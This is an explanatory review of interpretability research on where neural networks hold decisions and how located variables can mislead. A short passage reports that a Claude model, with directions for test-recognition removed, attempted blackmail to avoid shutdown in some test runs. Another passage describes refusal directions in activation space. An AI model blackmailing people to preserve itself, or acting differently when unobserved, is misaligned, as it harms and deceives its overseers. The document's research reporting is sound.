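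Because the plan lies in separate channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could also read part of the mechanism from the weights between them. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Where a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

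### The choice of an answer letter

In language models, the best-studied decision is the choice between answers to a multiple-choice question. Wiegreffe and colleagues switched Olmo's answer by replacing the whole vector at the final token in layer 24 of 32. They then replaced smaller parts of that layer and traced the effect to its attention block, then to a single head in that block.

The right letter doesn't yet have a high score at layer 24. The attention blocks in layers 26, 27 and 29 raise its score above those of the other letters. The swap therefore reveals the choice a few layers earlier than converting the activations directly into token scores would.

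The same layers were important for questions about colors, everyday situations and academic subjects, even though Olmo was much better at some of these than others. This suggests that the network has a common mechanism for choosing a letter, whatever knowledge the question requires. The location is less consistent across models. For example, the late switch to unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X happens at layer 29 in Olmo and at layer 23 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

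Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested copies of the base Olmo model saved during training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on the color questions rose from near chance to almost 100%, but stayed low on the harder ones. A model can therefore fail a multiple-choice test because it can't yet handle the format, or because it can handle the format but doesn't know the answer.

An earlier study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, also found a few heads that promote the right letter. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, those heads relied on the letter's place in the list, but this explanation didn't fully hold for labels other than A to D. Mueller and colleagues later used swaps that separated position from letter, which clarified what such heads and layers encode.

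### One refusal direction or several?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues presented evidence that a single direction in activation space mediates whether many chat models refuse a request. They found this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

This calculation gives exactly one direction for each layer and token, so it can't show how many there are. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found entire cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

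r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone has to influence refusal in the same way. Negative values are excluded because they could make one direction work against another.

Two directions can be at right angles in one layer and still affect each other through later layers, so a cone with several dimensions doesn't necessarily mean that there are several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are unaffected by interventions on the others. They found more than one, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

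*Minionese* (2026) extended the question to other languages and got a result closer to the original count. It fitted cones for a Qwen, an Aya and a Llama model and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along each direction. Along the main direction, the gaps were 9.7, 6.1 and 2.8 in English, and 5.3, 3.8 and 0.75 across other languages. The paper calls refusal across languages effectively one-dimensional. In the languages with the weakest coverage, the gap was close to zero in all three models. The paper attributes this to the models failing to represent the harm in those languages, not to a different refusal direction.

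These findings are compatible because the two papers count different things. Wollschläger and colleagues counted directions that change a model's behaviour under intervention, while *Minionese* fitted its directions to stored activations. A model could have several directions that influence refusal but only one shared across languages. It is also unclear how far any of these directions encodes the decision to refuse. Harmful and harmless requests differ in content as well as in the model's response, so a direction that separates them may partly encode a judgment that the request is harmful.

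### Answers and plans held in mind

Most of these language models are small. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for unspoken answers and plans in Anthropic's much more capable Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. For instance, moving the activations along the direction for "Rugby" makes the model more likely on average to say "Rugby", immediately or later in the text.

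To calculate these directions, the researchers first find how a small change to the residual stream in layer ℓ would affect the stream in the last layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers a thousand ordinary prompts, and for each position in a prompt it includes the effects on all later positions. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final vector into token scores gives one direction per token. Because the prompts are unrelated to the decision the researchers want to study, the directions are not fitted to that decision.

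They then intervene by swapping the amounts of two of these directions in the activations. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was prominent just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap uses no second input, but it still lets them predict a specific new answer. Across 14 such categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

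The same kind of swap also changed decisions and plans that the model had not been asked to report:

- In one prompt, the model chose between A and B after reading that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging them reversed the choice in both versions.
- In another, the model continued a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

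Beyond these single examples, the researchers ran larger tests on questions with an unspoken middle step. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first identify the spider. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain some of "8".

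The lens gave meaningful results from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Even within that range, a concept can be present without the model using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks.

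The researchers also studied a test scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the model had recognized a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognizing the test therefore seems to affect the decision, but it can't be the main reason for declining, since the model still declined in 93% of runs. The researchers chose the words from what the lens showed on the same six prompts, so this result is weak evidence about other scenarios.

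### Before or during the written reasoning?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can ask when a model makes a decision as well as where. The chain of thought might be how the model reaches its decision, or it might justify a decision the model has already made.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found evidence that reasoning models decide early whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the choice with high confidence from early activations, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the decision direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. When the choice reversed, the model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning. The low end of that range shows that a direction can predict a decision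 very well but have little effect on it.

In other cases, the decision occurs partway through the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely each answer was after every step of a model's reasoning. The model typically moved between guesses, then settled on a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Probes could detect this change, including on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Stopping the model at that point shortened its reasoning by up to 55% and barely affected its performance.

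Where a decision is located may also depend on how the model was trained. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes could often predict the final answers of ordinary instruction-tuned models before the models began to reason, and that steering could change those answers. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the probes were considerably less accurate on every dataset but one. On that dataset the probe scored above 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5, but steering still had almost no effect on the answer. The paper suggests that reasoning models work out most of the answer in their reasoning text, perhaps because their training rewards useful reasoning.

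Two other studies support this view for particular tasks. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation or stay silent. Before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify which of five types of situation it was in with about 50% accuracy, but could not detect the decision. By the end of the reasoning, the decision could be detected, and accuracy on the situation type had fallen to 33.5%. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a navigation model's written reasoning while keeping the images and instructions the same, and found that the model's decision depended on the new text. The paper notes that this result alone does not show whether the model followed the reasoning or simply copied direction words such as "turn right".

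A probe's success partway through the reasoning can also be misleading. If the model is about to name a candidate answer, the probe may detect that name rather than the final choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the upcoming name from the final choice by looking at the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and trains one probe for the candidate that comes next and another for the final answer. On its synthetic puzzles, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.178 for the final answer, no better than chance (0.180).

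The timing of a decision probably depends on what the decision requires. A request alone may contain enough information for a model to select a search tool, but a model usually has no answer to a multi-step puzzle until it has worked through the steps. Studies of tool calls and studies of puzzles can therefore reach opposite conclusions about timing and both be correct.

### How local, how deep and how general

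| Variable | Part | Depth | On unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the cheese | 11 of 128 channels in one layer | About halfway | Control weaker for squares far from the route to the corner |
| Planned Sokoban moves | 59 of 96 channels | All three layers | Worked on a much larger board after the weights were scaled up |
| Olmo's answer choice | One of 1,024 heads | Layer 24 of 32 | Same layer for other subjects, later layer for unusual labels |
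| Refusal | One direction or several | Varies by model | Carried over to many languages but not the weakest-covered ones |
| Claude's unspoken concepts | Two directions per swap | 38% to 92% | Worked on varied prompts, but poorly for number words |

The number of parts depends partly on how much information the variable contains. A Sokoban plan covers many squares, directions and future moves, so it must take up more of the network than a choice among four options. The single head in Olmo is also a special case because it writes to the final token, where the model has to produce its answer. It may pass the choice along rather than be the only place that holds it. In other models, Wong and colleagues could read the winning option much earlier in the prompt.

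In the language models, the decisions that researchers could change by intervening were mostly in the middle and later layers. This would be expected if the early layers are still processing the meaning of the text and the last few are preparing the next token. The Sokoban network has no such sequence because it runs the same three layers repeatedly, and each pass can improve the plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan their probes decoded became more accurate.

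The Sokoban studies also provide the best evidence that a result holds beyond the inputs used to find it. Bush and colleagues found plausible plans even in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues could also repeat their analysis on newly trained networks, which is practical for a small game-playing agent but not for a model the size of Claude.

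## When does a located variable mislead?

A part can pass a test for a variable and still mislead researchers about how the network works. The network may not use the part at all, or swapping its activations may itself cause the effect researchers were looking for. The method may also be flexible enough to find the variable anywhere.

### Readable but not needed

When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, neurons in one area of their brain carry a decision signal. In 2016, Katz and colleagues silenced this area and found little effect on the monkeys' choices. This shows that the monkeys could decide without that area's copy of the signal, but not that the signal is useless, since other areas may carry it too.

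A probe can succeed even on an artificial network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this on a BERT model with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

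The BERT experiment used 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some directions in the random network correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. Testing 200 unrelated directions should produce about ten such correlations by chance, and a standard correction would probably remove them. But a simple probe also predicted the label better than chance, which is harder to attribute to chance correlations. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe could probably still detect words like "terrible".

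Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. In a control task, researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose one probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a simpler probe scores 90% and 60%. The simpler probe is less accurate on parts of speech, but it is better evidence about the network because its selectivity is 30 points rather than 5.

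A control task measures what the probe can memorize, and a random network shows how much information is available without training. Neither shows that the trained network uses the variable. Amnesic probing is meant to test this by removing information about the variable from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### A swap that creates its own effect

Interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping activations along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

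Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units, here called u, v and w. Unit u equals x but has no outgoing weight. Unit v is always 0 but would strongly affect the output if it weren't. Unit w also equals x and carries it to the output. The output is w + 2v, which equals x as long as v is 0. Suppose the base input is x = −1, the source input is x = 1, and a positive output means "yes".

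| Part swapped | u | v | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (no) |
| u | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (no) |
| v | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (no) |
| u and v together | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (no) |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 in u and v | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (yes) |
| w | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (yes) |

The base and source differ by 2 in u and not at all in v. Swapping along the diagonal direction adds half of that difference, 1, to each unit. Any v above 0.5 makes the output positive here, even though w still holds −1. The diagonal combines u, which varies with x but can't affect the output, with v, which can affect the output but never varies.

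The same swap gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so the direction has an IIA of 100%. A researcher who ran DAS on u and v alone could find this direction and conclude that these units carry x to the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the names task. To choose between Mary and John, the model uses information about which name came first. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information into the residual stream at the last token, and that heads in later layers read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute very little.

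That block has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect the block's output, like u in the toy network. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was removed by swapping the value along each direction. At 100% the model has no preference left on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

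| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect came from the part of the direction that can't normally affect the output, and swapping the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. No part of the stream is disconnected from every later head, so there the researchers removed the part that three important heads can't read.

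A second reason to trust the direction in the residual stream is its similarity to a separately calculated direction, the one along which changing the stream would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call directions like the one in the MLP block "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the findings as facts about how networks distribute information over many units.

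Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the toy network, the output is w + 2v, so raising w by 2 and lowering v by 1 changes nothing. Part of the direction w is therefore disconnected from the output too. When they removed that part, only 20% of the swap's effect remained, so the test would classify w as an illusion.

The 20% figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled to length 1 after everything disconnected is removed. What remains is always a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the correct direction keeps 20% of its effect and the false one keeps 40%, but both keep all of it if rescaled. Either way, the test can't identify the correct direction in this network, because only one direction affects the output. GPT-2's MLP block has up to 768 directions that affect its output, so the test could be more informative there.

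Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 experiment didn't find a convincing direction. The swap in the MLP block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Their earlier study of Alpaca had found IIA of around 85% on unfamiliar inputs, so they consider 4.2% a failure to find anything. They also point out that the preference score can be high when nothing important has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has removed about half of the preference, but the model still gives the same answer.

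Makelov and colleagues had defended their score by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task. A component that removes half of the preference can't change the answer alone, but three such components together could.

The two groups also disagree about an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed the city that GPT-2 XL gave for a landmark, training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, which they consider an uninteresting causal model, and that it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. This criticism doesn't apply to the names experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

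The measurements on the names task aren't in dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, close to the original results. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. A swap can show that the network *could* respond to a direction, which Wu and colleagues find interesting in itself. But the warning is justified for anyone studying how the network makes decisions on ordinary inputs, because they need to know whether it normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues expect false directions in almost any MLP block between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it, and they recommend searching the residual stream instead.

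### Maps that can fit anything

DAS can only rotate the activations, so a more flexible map could find variables that it misses. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, which is true of texts and digital images.
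- Each layer gives different inputs different activations.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The map has to be reversible but can otherwise be as complicated as necessary. It converts the activations into new coordinates, the experimenter replaces some of these with coordinates from another input, and the reverse map converts the result back into activations. Usually no single input has the resulting combination of coordinates, so, roughly speaking, the reverse map can send it to whatever activation produces the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

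The second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third may fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested this separately.

The first test used the task with which Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. With a rotation, IIA again fell sharply in the third layer. With a nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the earlier evidence about where the network stores the comparisons disappeared. IIA was also over 80% when the nonlinear map was applied to a network with random weights.

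They then used the names task with Pythia, a family of language models, testing models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The causal model had one variable, the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear map, IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

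The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map had near-perfect IIA throughout training. With a rotation, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to believe from this that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task.

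Testing on new material can expose some misleading results. The nonlinear map's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low when the training and test prompts used different names, so the map had learned something about particular names instead of their order. An ordinary held-out test set wouldn't have revealed this, because the map generalized to new prompts with familiar names.

The dilemma resembles the older debate about probes, in which a more powerful probe could always score higher by learning the variable itself. Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. The theorem is one reason Arad and colleagues were cautious about the nonlinear methods in their competition. Limiting the search to rotations is reasonable for now, but it rests on an assumption about how networks store information, and a high IIA can't confirm that assumption.

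### Several explanations with the same score

Even among straight directions, more than one may fit perfectly. In the toy network with u, v and w, infinitely many directions have an IIA of 100%. The table lists four, again with x = −1 in the base and x = 1 in the source.

| Direction in (u, v, w) | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
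| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | (−1, 0.8, −0.6) | 1 |

One could reasonably prefer the first because it is a single unit, the third because it leaves the network in exactly the state that the source input would produce, or the fourth because it contains nothing that the output ignores. IIA doesn't distinguish between them, but the choice could matter later. For example, someone might monitor x by reading u, which would work until an unusual input made u differ from w.

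*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a problem of statistical identifiability. Researchers first choose a set of questions about the network, a class of possible explanations, and a way to measure errors. In a search for a variable, the questions are the interchange interventions, the explanations are the possible matches between the variable and the network's parts, and IIA is 1 minus the average error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as a rotation within the same subspace.

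According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, most common interpretability tasks aren't identifiable. It cites an exhaustive study of very small networks by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found many incompatible explanations for the same network and also found explanations for random networks. Many circuits remained even after they kept only those that were faithful and as small as possible, so preferring simple explanations isn't always enough to single one out.

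When several explanations fit the data equally well, researchers can consider a narrower class of explanations, such as only rotations, or test the network in more varied ways, for example with interchange interventions as well as ablations. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the best explanations would all still fit.

The network may implement one particular algorithm, but researchers need evidence that rules out the others to identify it. Someone who only wants to control the output may not need to rule them out. If several explanations still fit the evidence, researchers should report all of them. For parameter decomposition, where different random seeds produced quite different subcomponents, this would mean reporting what the runs have in common.

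### Needed, but for what?

Jonas and Kording (2017) tried out the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, a system that engineers already understand. They removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran several video games, and found some that were necessary for only one of the games. Each of these transistors performs a basic operation that all kinds of programs can use, and only one of the games happened to need it, so the result does not show that the transistor encodes something about that game.

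Researchers could misread an attention head's role in the same way. If removing the head makes a model worse at multiple-choice questions but not at two other tasks, the head might select the answer, or it might copy tokens in a way the other two tasks don't require. Testing more tasks or running an interchange intervention would help distinguish these explanations.

Even when a variable is located correctly, that location may not be the best place to edit it. ROME, a method for editing facts, makes a small change to the output weights of one MLP block, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where swaps suggest a model stores a fact did not predict where editing the fact worked best. Edits also succeeded in layers that didn't seem to store the fact.

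Makelov and colleagues offer false directions as an explanation. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, and they showed that this has nearly the same effect as intervening along a single direction in the MLP block, with a close match in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working, with every score below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact.

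An edit can work by creating a pathway that the model didn't use before. Such an edit still changes the model as intended, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original fact. Researchers who want to change a behaviour should compare edits in several layers, even if they think they know where the variable is.

### Checks before trusting a location

| Possible problem | Check | Reason for doubt |
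|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the variable itself | Train it on random labels | It scores almost as well |
| The swap opened an unused route | Swap the whole part, then only the portion that later layers can read | The effect mostly disappears |
| The map is too flexible | Test it on names or words that weren't in training | IIA drops sharply |
| Several explanations fit | Repeat the search with other seeds and kinds of input pair | The results disagree |
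| The part does a more general job | Test other tasks, and pairs where nothing should change | The swap disrupts those too |

None of these checks is decisive. The disconnected part of a direction can mislead, as the toy network showed, and a real variable may exist only for familiar words. A failed check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the location is wrong.

Running the entire method on a network with random weights helps with most of these problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the real network's score with those of several randomized networks. If the real network scores higher than all of 20 randomized ones, for example, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers don't have to train anything new for methods that analyze a finished model, although a method such as DAS has to repeat its own search on each network. Researchers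 can also randomize only one block to test whether its learned weights matter.

Researchers usually report IIA without any measure of uncertainty. If a swap succeeds on 90 out of 100 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so a method that scores 88% on the same number of pairs may be just as good. The interval doesn't include uncertainty from the search, which might have found a different direction with another seed. Even a high IIA supports the match only on the pairs tested, as Chang and colleagues note.

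A random network is a weak comparison because almost any training will change what a method finds. Saved copies from earlier in training can provide a harder one. Pythia's developers released many such copies, and Sutter and colleagues used them to find that their nonlinear map located the order of the names thousands of steps too early.

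## What is missed when parts are tested one at a time?

Suppose two parts of a network carry the same signal, and the network needs it from only one of them to answer correctly. Removing either part alone then doesn't affect its answers. An experimenter who tests the parts separately would conclude that the network needs neither, yet it fails when both are removed.

Now suppose that A and B carry different signals and the network needs both. Removing either part makes the network fail, so each seems responsible for all of the network's performance. Removing both does no more damage than removing one, so the two separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

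| Parts removed | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

A simple measure of the mismatch is

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

The effect of removing both parts, minus the effects of removing each one alone, is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either part is enough, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when the network needs both, and 0 when the parts contribute independently.

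Swapping values between inputs can mislead in the same way, but the result depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose either of two signals, A and B, is enough to switch the output on. If both are off in the base input, copying in A from a source input where it is on switches the output on, so the test finds A. If both are on in the base, switching A off does nothing. When the network needs both signals, switching A off changes the output if both were on, but switching A on does nothing if both were off. Running each pair of inputs in both directions can therefore expose some parts that removal would miss.

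Testing every combination of parts would find what single tests miss, but it takes too long. At ten tests a second, the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 parts would take 14 hours for a single prompt. Testing pairs can also miss parts, because if any one of three parts is enough on its own, removing two of them changes nothing. Testing the 166 million or so groups of three would take more than six months.

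### Spare heads in the names task

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model comes from the names task, where GPT-2 small has to predict that John gives something to Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model does this using a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others pass this information to the end of the prompt. There, three heads called name movers copy the other name, "Mary", into the output.

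On average, the model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, this gap shrank by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affected the output and found that others were now doing the copying. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, but the others had behaved differently. For example, two had copied both names equally, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses, which meant copying "John".

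The MLP blocks were redundant too. GPT-2 could still do the task with any one block removed, except the first, but couldn't do it at all with every block after the first removed.

The same circuit also contains heads that depend on other heads. One group computes the position of the first "John", and four later heads use this to steer the name movers' attention away from it. Wang and colleagues found that altering the position signal in the first group's output reduced the model's preference by at least 88% as much as altering the output of the four later heads. Adding the two effects would count most of the drop twice, because the two groups are steps in a single chain.

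### Repair after a removal

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the backup heads. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so the behaviour must have another cause, at least in that model.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is removed and the rest of the network responds. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information.

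When researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts and removed whole layers, so the experiment couldn't show which attention heads were responding.

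In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found such repair after removing many of the late heads, one at a time, in several families of models. The amount varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for repair by assuming that it restores a fixed share of a part's effect, such as 70%.

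Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or MLP blocks. Before scoring the tokens, the model divides the final vector by a number that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head provides 0.5 of this, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for about 30% of the repair they measured.

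### Repair that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a network usually doesn't react to damage, although the word "repair" suggests that it does. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

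Instead of removing the core neurons, the researchers moved them gradually from their normal value to the value they take on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured how much various later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons no longer favor either verdict, and −1 after a full swap. Suppose a later neuron contributes 0.5 on its own and has a slope γ of −1.5. In the intact model, it contributes −1, which counts against the verdict. When λ is 0, it contributes 0.5, which supports the verdict. An experimenter who compared only these two states might think the neuron had begun to compensate, although its contribution followed the same rule in both.

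Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the names task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

This explanation is convincing for the true-or-false task, but the main experiments cover only one type of question and one token, so it may not explain all of the irregular repair in ordinary text. It also doesn't make removing one part at a time a more reliable test. In models with two core neurons, making small changes to both at once affected the later directions more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. When the experimenter changed only one, the other still carried much of the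 signal.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair in six Pythia models on the names task. In each model, they removed enough name-copying heads to reduce direct support for the right name by the same amount. When that amount was 0.5 logits, the smallest model (410 million parameters) made up the whole loss, while the largest (12 billion) was still 0.38 short.

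In a second experiment, they removed slightly more and held some of the remaining heads at their normal outputs so those heads couldn't respond. They first held only the backup heads, then also the suppressors, which normally lower the score of the right name.

| Model | Direct support removed | Fall in preference | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
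| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model's output favored the right name slightly more after the damage. Most of the repair became visible only when the researchers held both the backup heads and the suppressors fixed. Holding only the backup heads fixed made little difference, which could have suggested that there was hardly any repair to find.

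The suppressors explain much of the difference between the models. In the 410-million-parameter model, they normally take about 1.1 logits away from the right name, so it can gain a lot when they weaken. In the largest model, they take away only about 0.2. Its backup heads still help, but the response is spread over more of them. At 12 billion parameters, 34 heads account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one head at 1 billion.

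Repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at very low precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct support, but the model's preference fell by only 0.54.

On this task, removing a head understates its contribution more in small models than in large ones. Someone comparing the same kind of head across model sizes could therefore mistake a change in repair for a change in the head itself. The researchers found a similar trend in OPT, another family of models, but didn't test other tasks.

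### Parts whose job depends on the context

Testing a part in isolation also encourages researchers to assign it a single function. *Getting over Atomism* criticizes this habit in neuroscience. It uses "atomism" to mean the view that scientists can describe what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and should then explain the whole from those descriptions.

One example is MT, a brain area that neuroscientists had long described as processing motion. Later experiments found that MT also represents depth, even when nothing is moving. About 94% of its cells respond to both, so the area doesn't divide into motion cells and depth cells.

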